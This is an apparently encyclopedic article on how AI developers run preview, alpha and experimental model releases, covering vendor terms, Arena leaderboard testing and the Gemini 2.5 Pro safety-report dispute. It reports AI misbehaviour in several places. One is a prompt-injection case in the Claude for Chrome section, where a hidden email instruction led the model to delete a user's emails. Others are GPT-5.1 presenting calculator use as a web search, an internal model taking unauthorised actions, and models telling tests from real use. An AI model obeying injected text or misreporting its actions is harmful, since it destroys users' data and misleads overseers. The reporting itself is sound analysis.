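# Preview, experimental and alpha releases of AI models before general availability

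## What a preview release of an AI model is

A preview release is any release of an AI model to outside users before its developer declares the model generally available. General availability means the developer offers the model to all its customers as a finished, supported product. A model may first spend weeks or months under a label such as "experimental", "preview", "beta" or "alpha". Companies use these words loosely (Google publishes its own definitions), so a reader can infer little from the label alone about how many people have access. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT began in November 2022 as a preview that anyone could join. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the preview of its model GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners (Constantin, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, 2026).

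### The stages before general availability

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at five years of releases and found no overarching standard for releasing a model responsibly. Developers take different steps in different orders, but they usually start with a few insiders and widen access until everyone can use the model.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Did they choose to? | What the developer can learn |
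|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Staff | It is part of their job | Scores on known tasks and known faults; the impressions of experienced staff |
| Red teaming | Specialists who try to make the model fail | Yes, usually for pay | Whether a determined person can get past the safeguards |
| Opt-in alpha or limited preview | Volunteers, or testers whom the developer has picked | Yes | Detailed comments from real work, including faults that nobody had listed |
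| Open preview | Anyone who signs up | Yes | How a large and mixed crowd uses the model |
| A/B test | A random share of ordinary users | No | Whether people respond differently to the new model and the old one |
| Staged rollout | A growing share of ordinary users | No | Rarer faults, before they reach everybody |

Internal testing begins with offline evaluations, fixed sets of questions that staff put to the model with no user present. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists such sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also describes "vibe checks", in which experienced staff spend a long time with the model and judge whether its answers feel right. Staff may then use the model for their own work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research in sealed-off computing environments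 and external release.

Red teaming is a paid attempt to make a model fail. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside red-teamers tested it for four dangers, which OpenAI listed in a paper for that year's UK AI Safety Summit: help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons; added cyber risk; risks from the tools the model could operate; and an ability to copy itself. Red-teamers given specific dangers to test for learn a lot about those dangers but much less about what ordinary customers will encounter.

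An opt-in alpha and a limited preview come at about the same stage, but users volunteer for an alpha, whereas the developer picks or vets the testers for a limited preview. This is why companies also speak of trusted-tester programmes. The testers can include outside experts. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, describes releases in which auditors and red-teamers get the model before the public does, so that the developer can add safeguards between stages.

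In an A/B test, the developer gives the new model to a randomly chosen group of users, keeps a comparison group on the old one, and looks for differences. Because chance alone determines who gets which model, a difference too large to be luck must come from the model. Previews lack this strength because their users choose to take part. The weakness of A/B tests is that the developer compares only what it records, which at OpenAI meant thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. An update to GPT-4o did well on such measures in April 2025, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

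A staged rollout also reaches people who did not ask for the new model. The developer gives it to a growing share of users, perhaps 1%, then 10%, then everyone, and stops if trouble appears. The similar phrase "staged release" has an older meaning, which is publishing different versions of a model in stages rather than giving the same model to more users. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 this way, in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that larger versions wrote better and so were more open to misuse, and that findings from the small ones could guide decisions about the rest.

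Not every model goes through all of this. A new product has no old version to compare it with, so an A/B test makes little sense. An update to an existing chatbot may skip the preview. In 2025, OpenAI described a process for ChatGPT updates that went from internal checks and red teaming to a small A/B test. After the GPT-4o update went wrong, the company proposed adding an opt-in alpha in some cases.

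### Why developers want outside users

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes three problems with testing a model before release. Developers have to know which harm to measure before they can build a test for it. They also tend to pick prompts that are hard, alarming or similar to past problems, so the failure rate on the test is a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary use. Finally, models have become good at telling a test from a real conversation, which may change how they behave. GPT-5.2 classed almost every item in some traditional test sets as a test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

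Test-writers would be unlikely to think of some faults, such as the "calculator hacking" that OpenAI found in GPT-5.1. The model did arithmetic with its web-browsing tool and presented this to the user as a search.

Real use can reveal such things even when the users are staff. Tarre reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) that OpenAI had paused internal access to a model built to work on its own for long periods, because monitored use inside the company had revealed behaviour that existing tests had missed. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take actions that users had not authorised. OpenAI restored limited internal access in July 2026. But an AI company's staff are not typical users. They know how these systems work, and few of them will ask a model to explain a benefits letter or settle a family argument.

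OpenAI now has a partial substitute for outside testers, called deployment simulation. It takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model, and counts the faults. Half of the resulting forecasts of how often a fault would occur after release were within a factor of about 1.5 of the true rate. This accuracy weakens the case for using a preview merely to count faults that the developer already knows about. But the simulation uses what people asked the previous model, and OpenAI warns that they may ask different things of a more capable one. Previews are still useful for discovering these new requests, because only people with access to the new model can show what they are.

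### From "A" tests to research previews

These terms are much older than the AI models they now describe. From at least the 1950s, IBM ran an "A" test before announcing a product and a "B" test before manufacturing it. IBM dropped the terms in the 1960s, but other companies adopted them and changed their meaning: alpha came to mean testing inside the company, and beta meant testing by customers. OpenAI departs from this usage by applying "alpha" to tests with outside volunteers. The labels also became somewhat less meaningful over time. Google kept Gmail in beta until July 2009, long after the email service had come into wide use, and since Windows 8 Microsoft has called its unfinished software a "preview" instead.

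In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, then its newest language model, through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to a model running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI (2020) said it chose a "private beta rather than general availability" because it could not foresee all the consequences of the technology. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the beta would be free and last two months. People had to apply, and in July MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* described the company as "drip-feeding" the software to those it selected. By September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications. When it announced a licence for Microsoft, OpenAI (2020) called the June beta its "first commercial product".

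ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" that required no application. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that there was "a lot more demand" than expected, according to Bloomberg's *This AI Chatbot Is Blowing People’s Minds. Here’s What It’s Been Writing* (2022). A million people had signed up by the time the newsletter article *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* appeared shortly afterwards, which made the preview hard to distinguish from a launch.

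Companies have since begun applying preview labels to models they did not build. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) that Google Cloud opened an invite-only preview of three OpenAI models in October 2026. Approved businesses could use the models for development and internal testing, but not in products for their own customers.

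### What a preview is for

Developers release previews to gather feedback, to limit harm while they try out safeguards, and to reach the market early. One preview can serve all three purposes, but each requires a different kind of tester.

A developer that releases a preview for feedback wants to learn about faults it hasn't found itself, so the best testers are a large and varied group. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI (2022) published a list of known faults, including plausible but false answers, wordiness, and replies that changed with small changes in the phrasing of a question. It asked users for "issues that we are not already aware of", and was particularly interested in harmful replies that came up in ordinary conversation without anyone trying to provoke them. It also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits.

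*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a gradual release intended to limit harm. The developer starts by giving a small, selected group access to a model that stays on the developer's own computers. If a fault turns up, the developer can update or withdraw every copy with little disruption, and the damage is likely to be smaller because fewer people had access. This approach is part of a wider idea called structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to the researcher Toby Shevlane. Under structured access, the developer provides a model only through an interface it controls, so that it can monitor use, enforce its rules and end people's access.

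OpenAI gave much the same reason for offering GPT-3 only through an API, although it had let people download GPT-2. The API let OpenAI approve customers and uses. Before an application went live, OpenAI asked how open-ended it was, who would use it, and how its developer planned to deal with misuse.

This kind of control is imperfect. Solaiman points out that approved users can share passwords or screens with people the developer hasn't approved. If a model's weights leak (the numbers that make up a trained model, and all anyone needs to run a copy), nobody can recall them. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers for a while before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Restricting access still keeps some people out, and Solaiman does not treat these failures as a reason to abandon it.

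Developers mention the commercial purpose least in safety documents, though OpenAI was open about it in 2020. Its announcement of the GPT-3 beta described the API as a source of revenue to help cover its costs, and as a way it hoped to learn from partners what goes wrong in real use. Customers who join an early release can start building on a model months before it is finished, and some will keep using it after launch. A developer with this aim wants testers who may later pay, and has some reason not to search too thoroughly for faults that would delay the launch.

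A preview can therefore succeed at one purpose and fail at another. Limiting access to twenty vetted partners may be a sensible way to contain misuse but teach the developer little about how the public will treat a chatbot.

### System cards, and two questions about previews

Most of what outsiders know about a new model's safety comes from its system card, a public report on the model's capabilities, the safety tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. Google publishes a shorter version called a model card. In its system cards, OpenAI has reported, for example, how a model responds to requests for disallowed sexual content and whether it lies about the tools it has used. Outsiders have little to check without a card, though they have to take much of it on trust because the developer writes it.

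People who choose to test a model early may not meet the problems that everyone else will meet. Volunteers differ from the whole population of users because they volunteered, an effect statisticians call self-selection, and partners picked by the developer differ in other ways. Even a very large preview captures only how people use a model at the time. In May 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT became public, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year before.

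A preview label may also change what a developer must publish about safety, and when. OpenAI said in the same post that it describes its safety testing in system cards "for big new launches". The developer usually decides whether a preview counts as such a launch. If it does, the card is due on the day the preview opens. Otherwise, a million people may be using the model before anyone outside the company can read its safety test results.

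## Choosing the kind of channel and its terms

A developer can let outsiders try a model in five main ways. It can open the model to anyone through an endpoint, an address to which customers' software sends requests. It can invite volunteers to an opt-in alpha, choose organisations for a limited preview, or run a pilot with a fixed number of places and add more as its safeguards improve. It can also put the model on somebody else's website under a code name. Companies mix these arrangements and their terms vary, but the table shows the usual pattern.

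| Channel | Who gets in | Can the developer trace feedback to a user? | What testers know | How the developer may use their data | What the channel cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open experimental or preview endpoint | Anyone with an account | Requests, yes; comments on a public forum, not always | The model's name, and that it may change or disappear | Often depends on whether the customer pays | What people do who would never pick an unfinished model |
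| Opt-in alpha | Volunteers, sometimes by invitation | Yes, through the account | That they are testing early and may lose access | Sometimes for training, as a condition of joining | How common a fault would be among people who did not volunteer |
| Limited preview | Organisations that the developer picks | Yes, often through a named contact | The model's name, price and main safeguards | As each organisation's contract allows | How the public would use the model |
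| Capped pilot | A fixed number of people from a waitlist, then more | Yes, through the account | The known risks, and which uses to avoid | To improve the model and its safeguards | Rare faults, and faults in the uses that testers avoid |
| Anonymous test | Anyone who visits the site | Usually not | That the model is unreleased or its maker hidden | The developer receives conversations and may train on them, depending on the site | Why a particular person disliked an answer |

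### Google's labels for open endpoints

On its developer pages in July 2026, Google sorted versions of its Gemini models into four groups:

- A stable name refers to one particular model, which usually doesn't change. Google recommends stable models for most production apps, meaning products that real customers rely on.
- A preview model "may be used for production". Google typically charges for it, may limit how many requests a customer can send, and gives at least two weeks' notice before deprecating it.
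- "Latest" is an alias, a name that Google can point to a different version. It leads to the newest release of a given type of model, whether that is stable, preview or experimental. Google emails customers two weeks before changing it.
- An experimental model is typically unsuitable for production. Google releases these models to gather feedback and to get updates to developers quickly, and it may withdraw them.

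A hurried programmer could miss that, if a business builds on the "latest" alias, its customers could be using an experimental model two weeks after an emailed notice. Google considers most experimental models unsuitable for those customers.

Google used to be much stricter about previews. In May 2024, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibited customers from using anything marked "Preview" in production. In about March 2025, Google still described its experimental models as "not for production use", although the menu on its website for trying out models labelled them "Preview". By September 2025, Google warned in *Gemini models* that a preview model "may not be suitable for production use". Ten months later, it wrote there that a preview model "may be used for production".

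Customers gained something from the last change, because Google had previously promised no notice period for previews. But the preview label became a weaker warning. It now means that a model may disappear at short notice, but not that Google thinks the model is unready for real users. The warning is also hard to act on when the newest models are previews. In July 2026 Google offered Gemini 3.1 Pro only as a preview, so anyone who wanted a general-purpose Pro model newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro had to use a preview.

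The change also affects who tests the model. When a business puts a preview model into its product, the product's users test the model too, perhaps without knowing it. That probably makes the testers more like the general public, which helps Google find ordinary faults. But the only person who chose to try an unfinished model may be a programmer at the business.

### Preview terms at other companies

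Google Cloud has moved in the same direction. In September 2025, its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025) ruled out commercial and production use. By April 2026, Google Cloud had exempted several Gemini 3 models on its main AI platform, and by November it had extended the exemption to 17 named models and to paid previews in general. Customers may use the remaining previews only for evaluation and testing, and may not show the output to a third party.

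Microsoft still restricts the use of early previews on its Azure cloud, which include anything it labels "frontier", "early access", "private preview", "research" or "experimental". Unless a product's documentation makes an exception, customers may only test these previews internally and send Microsoft feedback. They may not share them with anyone else or use them in a "live" setting. Google no longer restricts previews in the Gemini API in this way.

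OpenAI's *Service Terms* put alpha, preview, early access and beta releases into a single category, "Beta Services". In a 2024 version, OpenAI offered these "as-is" and reserved the right to use what customers sent to improve its services. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Services Agreement*, a customer can end the contract if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but not if the update affects a beta feature.

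Whether Google uses testers' data has depended more on whether the service is paid than on how the release is labelled. Google uses prompts and answers from unpaid services to improve its products, but promises not to do this with paid services. A developer that wants to study real conversations therefore has a reason to make its preview free, while a business with confidential material has a reason to pay.

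### Opt-in alphas and limited previews

The alpha that OpenAI proposed after the failed GPT-4o update was for users "interested in giving us direct feedback". The company had already used the word in 2024 for an early version of ChatGPT's voice mode. According to TestingCatalog's *Here is what to expect from the limited alpha*, OpenAI invited a small number of users and warned them that access could change and that it would train its models on their audio and video. Anyone who turned off training in the settings would apparently also leave the alpha. A condition like this filters the volunteers a second time, because the people who care most about privacy drop out and the developer doesn't hear their complaints.

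In a limited preview, the developer chooses who takes part. According to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, only invited organisations with an OpenAI account representative could join the GPT-5.6 preview. There was no waitlist, and participants sent their comments through that representative. OpenAI can ask these participants exactly what they were doing when something went wrong, which is much harder when the feedback is a thumbs-down from an unknown user.

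### A capped pilot: Claude for Chrome

A capped pilot suits a product that could do real damage, because it limits how many people are exposed while the developer works on defences. Anthropic took this approach in August 2025 with a browser extension that lets its Claude models read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced 1,000 places for Max plan subscribers, with a waitlist, and Anthropic planned to widen access gradually.

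The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in a web page, email or document. In one test, an email contained instructions to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking. Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its safety measures and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions in hidden form fields, new defences cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

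The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a tool was a good idea without completely reliable protection. The figure overstates the risk to a typical tester. It is the success rate of deliberate attacks, which most browsing sessions won't include, and Anthropic measured it in an "autonomous mode" that users had to switch on. In the default mode, Claude asked before it bought, published or shared anything sensitive. Even so, one success in nine is a lot for software that can read a person's email, and it is a good reason to start with 1,000 people instead of a million.

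Anthropic said it went outside the company because its own tests could not reproduce what people ask for, which sites they visit and how attacks appear in practice. But it also looked for testers without sensitive set-ups, advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites, and blocked some categories of site altogether. These sensible precautions meant the pilot could reveal little about the situations where an attack would harm a user most.

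In November 2025 Anthropic moved the Claude in Chrome extension from research preview to beta and opened it to all Max subscribers. By then Anthropic was testing it with an automated attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 10.8% of attacks succeeded with the old safeguards and 1.9% with the improved ones. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 1.4%, though Anthropic warned that even 1% was a meaningful risk. By late August 2026 the extension had reached every paid plan, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

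Anthropic used a harder test for the general release, with attacks from professional red-teamers, so these figures do not show a steady decline. Opus 4.5 failed 16.7% of the time on this test, even with the best safeguards from November 2025. That is more than ten times the failure rate Anthropic had published for the same model about nine months earlier, mainly because the attacks were stronger. Among newer models with newer safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

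All these rates come from staged attacks. Anthropic doesn't report in any of the three announcements how often pilot users encountered a real attack, so outsiders can't tell how much the testers contributed. The only clue is that Anthropic lists "real-world monitoring" among the sources of its attack library. The finished product also works differently from the version most testers would have used. Claude now goes ahead by default with actions that pass a safety classifier (a program that checks each action first), and users who want to approve each action themselves have to change a setting.

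### Anonymous tests and Llama 4 Maverick

Anonymous testing is meant to stop a famous name from influencing how people judge a model. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names and combines the votes into a ranking. Since March 2024, developers have been able to enter unreleased models under code names. Under the original rules, LMSYS, which then ran the site, gave the developer the model's rating privately, along with a sample of up to 20% of the votes (LMSYS, 2024). The developer could withdraw the model at any time. The practice became common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 such tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

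LMArena's *FAQ* explains that the code names belong to pre-release models and that the site may publish users' conversations. The site does not link votes to people, so a developer cannot ask a voter what was wrong with an answer.

Because results stay private, a developer can enter many versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main site in the run-up to Meta's release of Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43.

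The statistical problem is that every score contains some luck, since it rests on a limited number of votes. Suppose a developer tests N versions, obtains the scores s₁ to s_N and keeps the highest. On average, that maximum is greater than a single score would be:

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k]

This is true even if the versions are identical. As a rough illustration, suppose 27 identical copies have scores with a 95% margin of error of ±22 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring copy will score about 22 points too high on average.

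Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself with two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who keeps the best of several scores benefits from this noise. Arena's argument about the size of the effect was stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated testing ten versions and found a gain of about 100 points (elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points from twenty). Arena pointed out that this result depended on how much they assumed scores would vary. It estimated a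 gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. Arena said that private testing was open to everyone, as long as it had capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Neither side is neutral, since most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and Arena relies on developers to supply it with models.

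Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to, say, three private versions at a time. Arena adopted neither recommendation, and its rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allow developers to test several versions and see the results in private. But when a model tested this way goes public, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release. This is a reasonable way to correct for luck, because a version that won by chance has no advantage in the new votes.

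New votes on the same model don't help if the developer releases a different one, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Meta's launch text, reproduced by Willison, advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta said it had "optimized" the version "for conversationality", as quoted by AINews. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and The Decoder (2025) noted longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. People who tried the released model found that it lacked this style. LMArena then scored the released model, which ranked below the older GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Wiggers's *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*.

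Meta had some defence. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Willison quotes LMArena as saying that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters. That criticism seems fair, since most readers would take "experimental" to mean an early version of the model they were about to get. A developer that wants a model's score on Arena before the public release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the score if they differ.

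Model marketplaces allow anonymous tests on longer and more realistic work. OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, runs a Stealth Program. Under its *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), users get a model free for a limited time and provide their data in return. The hidden developer receives their prompts and the model's answers, with a scrambled identifier in place of each user's identity. It may train on this data only if the model's listing discloses this, and only to improve that model. The terms were looser in OpenRouter's earlier *Cypher Alpha* (2025) listing, which also let the developer use the material to improve "other products and services".

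Such tests can be very large. LexisNexis carried a report in March 2026 that a model called Hunter Alpha had quickly processed more than 160 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. But the secrecy creates problems for users. In August 2026 an unnamed company offered a model called Ox Alpha on terms that let the company keep users' prompts but not train on them. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* explained that European businesses could not properly use the model, because data protection law requires a contract with a named company. Before the developer announced the model as GLM-5.3-Flash, Netcraft found unofficial websites using the Ox Alpha name that could intercept what people typed. Because the developer was unknown, users had no official website to check these against.

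The anonymity may not last. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* advises companies to assume that skilled users will work out who made a model from clues such as error messages and how it splits text into tokens. Once testers have a good guess, the maker's reputation can influence their judgement again.

### Consent in unannounced A/B tests

In all five channels, users have chosen to try an unfinished model or to use a site that offers them. Arena voters can't tell which of two answers came from an unreleased model, but they can find out beforehand that some do. In an unannounced A/B test, by contrast, the developer chooses for its users, who may never learn that they were included.

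In November 2026, iFeng's *OpenAI即将发布新模型？* (2026) reported an apparent example. Several users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed an unreleased model called GPT-6.2 Astra in their usage records. It had handled about 19.8% of requests, while the menu still showed the older GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had not confirmed a test by then. After the GPT-4o episode, the company had promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, but that promise did not clearly cover Codex or experiments that precede an update.

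Developers have a statistical reason not to ask users for consent. If users could decline, those who remained would again be volunteers. A general notice that such tests take place, with an opt-out setting, would probably reduce accuracy only slightly if few people opted out. Without any notice, users can't take precautions. The testers of Claude for Chrome knew to keep it away from their medical and financial accounts because Anthropic had told them what they were testing.

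## Publishing a safety report: the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Testers usually have to rely on a system card to learn which risks to guard against. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model, available to the public without one. The dispute that followed was largely about whether Google could label the model "experimental" to delay a safety report it had promised governments it would publish.

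### From March to August 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March to developers in Google AI Studio and to Gemini Advanced subscribers in the Gemini app. In the announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025), claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", asked for feedback, and promised prices for "scaled production use" within weeks. Google did not publish a model card with the release. Within days it had also given the model to the app's free users, who numbered hundreds of millions according to TIME.

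On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was delayed because the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google released such models in a limited way, used the feedback to improve them, and published a card at the production launch. However, Google released this model to every free user, which does not seem limited.

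The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release and two months before general availability, so it came sooner than Doshi had implied. By then Google was calling the model a "preview", though the model had not changed, as Google later confirmed in a footnote to the card. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) put the card's length at six pages, while TIME counted eight. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and noted that it lacked red-teaming results. He suspected that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had decided to hold back the results until every user had the model. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

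On 28 April Google added a much longer account of its tests for dangerous capabilities, and on 9 May it updated the card again to cover a new version of the model. The tests compare a model with "critical capability levels", the points at which it could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level. In the May version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind reported that the March model had passed the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. The model had not reached the critical level, but Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach it. The company promised more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. The finding was not an emergency, but safety reports exist to disclose findings like it, and people had been using the model for more than a month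 before it was published.

Google published the longer technical report with general availability on 17 June, 12 weeks after the public first got the model. Doshi (2025) linked to it in Google's post announcing general availability, *We’re expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*. The report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers the whole model family and includes the dangerous-capability tests. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, instead put its publication in late June, "months after the full version was released".

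The finished model was not new on that day either. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) wrote in *Gemini 2.5*, a post for developers, that it had "no changes from the 06-05 preview". Anyone using that preview, dated 5 June, therefore already had the final model, though it was still labelled a preview. Doshi also said that companies such as Snap had been using the latest versions in production for weeks.

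On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty parliamentarians from Westminster and the devolved legislatures had signed it, and the list has since grown to 63. The signatories accused Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had been among those checking Gemini 2.5.

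### What Google had promised

Google had made two main sets of promises, both voluntary, unlike the statutory duties that some developers now have. The first is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The second is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Fortune and TIME both date the summit to February. The AGORA archive has a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

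| Promise | Wording | What triggers it | Deadline for publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, commitment 6 | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" | Public release of a model more powerful than the industry frontier | None |
| Seoul, commitment I | Assess risks, including "before deploying that model or system" | Deployment, among other stages | None, since this is a promise to assess |
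| Seoul, commitment VII | "Provide public transparency on the implementation" of the other commitments | No particular event | None |
| Seoul, commitment VIII | "Explain how, if at all, external actors" help to assess risks | No particular event | None |

The White House promise applies to public releases, including those labelled "experimental", and a model that hundreds of millions of people can use has surely been publicly released. The promise covers only models that are "overall more powerful" than any already released, and Nolan and Kahn concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly" in scope. Google might have disputed this because Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat its model by 70.3% to 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of practical programming, but Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader on most other tests.

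Google was therefore obliged to publish a report, but the commitment sets no deadline. Read literally, it allows a model card to appear three weeks after release, or even twelve. The document's introduction makes that reading harder to defend, because it describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" and includes publishing the test results in that duty.

A release's label could matter more under the Seoul commitments. Commitment I uses the word "deploying", which AGORA's copy doesn't define, so a company could argue that an experimental release comes before deployment. Google may not have needed this argument, since it said it had tested the model before 25 March. Companies also promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Even PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses Google of breaking only the "spirit"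 of this commitment.

Their case on commitment VIII is stronger, because no event triggers that commitment and Google could not postpone it by calling the model experimental. In April, Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. The model card of 28 April mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google did not name any until August, when it told TIME that they included the UK institute and the companies Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google explained little when it did not say whether a government had tested the model, even if one reads commitment VIII as asking only for a general description of how outsiders take part, not a list of names for each model.

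Google also told TIME that the UK institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release on 25 March, but did not give the date. Testers who get a model after its release can still find faults for the developer to fix, but they can't influence the decision to release it. Google had let the institute evaluate earlier Gemini models. It was not the only company to fall short. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had yet to provide it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

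### Defining deployment as public access

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) asked Google to define deployment, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and identify the outside testers of each model, with dates. The proposed definition was "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed". Under this definition, Google would have deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, whatever it called the release, and would have had to finish its risk assessment by then. The signatories also wanted a timetable because the definition would not have set a date for publishing the results.

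This is close to what most people would mean by deployment, and it fits the Gemini case well, but it is less clear for some other release channels. A limited preview for twenty partners would not count as deployment. A pilot with 1,000 places and a waitlist might or might not count. An unreleased model under a code name on Arena would count, because anyone can visit the site, yet a safety report naming the developer would ruin the anonymous test. Gemini 2.5 Pro entered Arena's ranking in first place on the day of its release, so people had presumably been voting on it beforehand. A rule based on the number of people who can use a model might work better for these cases, but someone would have to set the threshold.

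### Whether an unfinished model needs a report

Google's position has some merit. Developers release previews to change the model, so a report written on the first day of a preview may be wrong by launch. Between the March and May versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics test fell from 86.7% to 83.0%, while its score on one coding test rose from 70.4% to 75.6%. The model also became better at following instructions while staying safe. The version that became generally available in June differed from both.

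But the findings about severe risks hardly changed. The March model solved 21 of the 48 challenges Google reported from its new cybersecurity benchmark, and the May model solved 22. Neither reached a critical capability level. In the other three areas (weapons of mass destruction, AI research and deception), Google didn't repeat the tests on the May version. It reasoned that the March version had stayed below the alert thresholds, which are low enough to leave a margin for later improvements. If Google can use one version's results to judge the next, the chance that they will go out of date is a weak reason to withhold them.

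Google also needed feedback to finish the model, and Doshi thanked users for it at general availability. Requiring a developer to write a thorough report before opening a preview delays both the preview and the feedback, although publishing a card does not stop users from sending feedback. Three weeks is a long delay when competitors release new models every month or two.

The critics' main point was that the public bears the risk from the first day of a release. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared Google to a carmaker that asks drivers for feedback when the brakes fail. The comparison is right that users take the risk, since many people using Gemini 2.5 Pro in April had found it in an ordinary consumer app and had no report to consult. It is partly unfair to Google, because the company said it had tested the model and most chatbot faults are much less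 dangerous than failed brakes.

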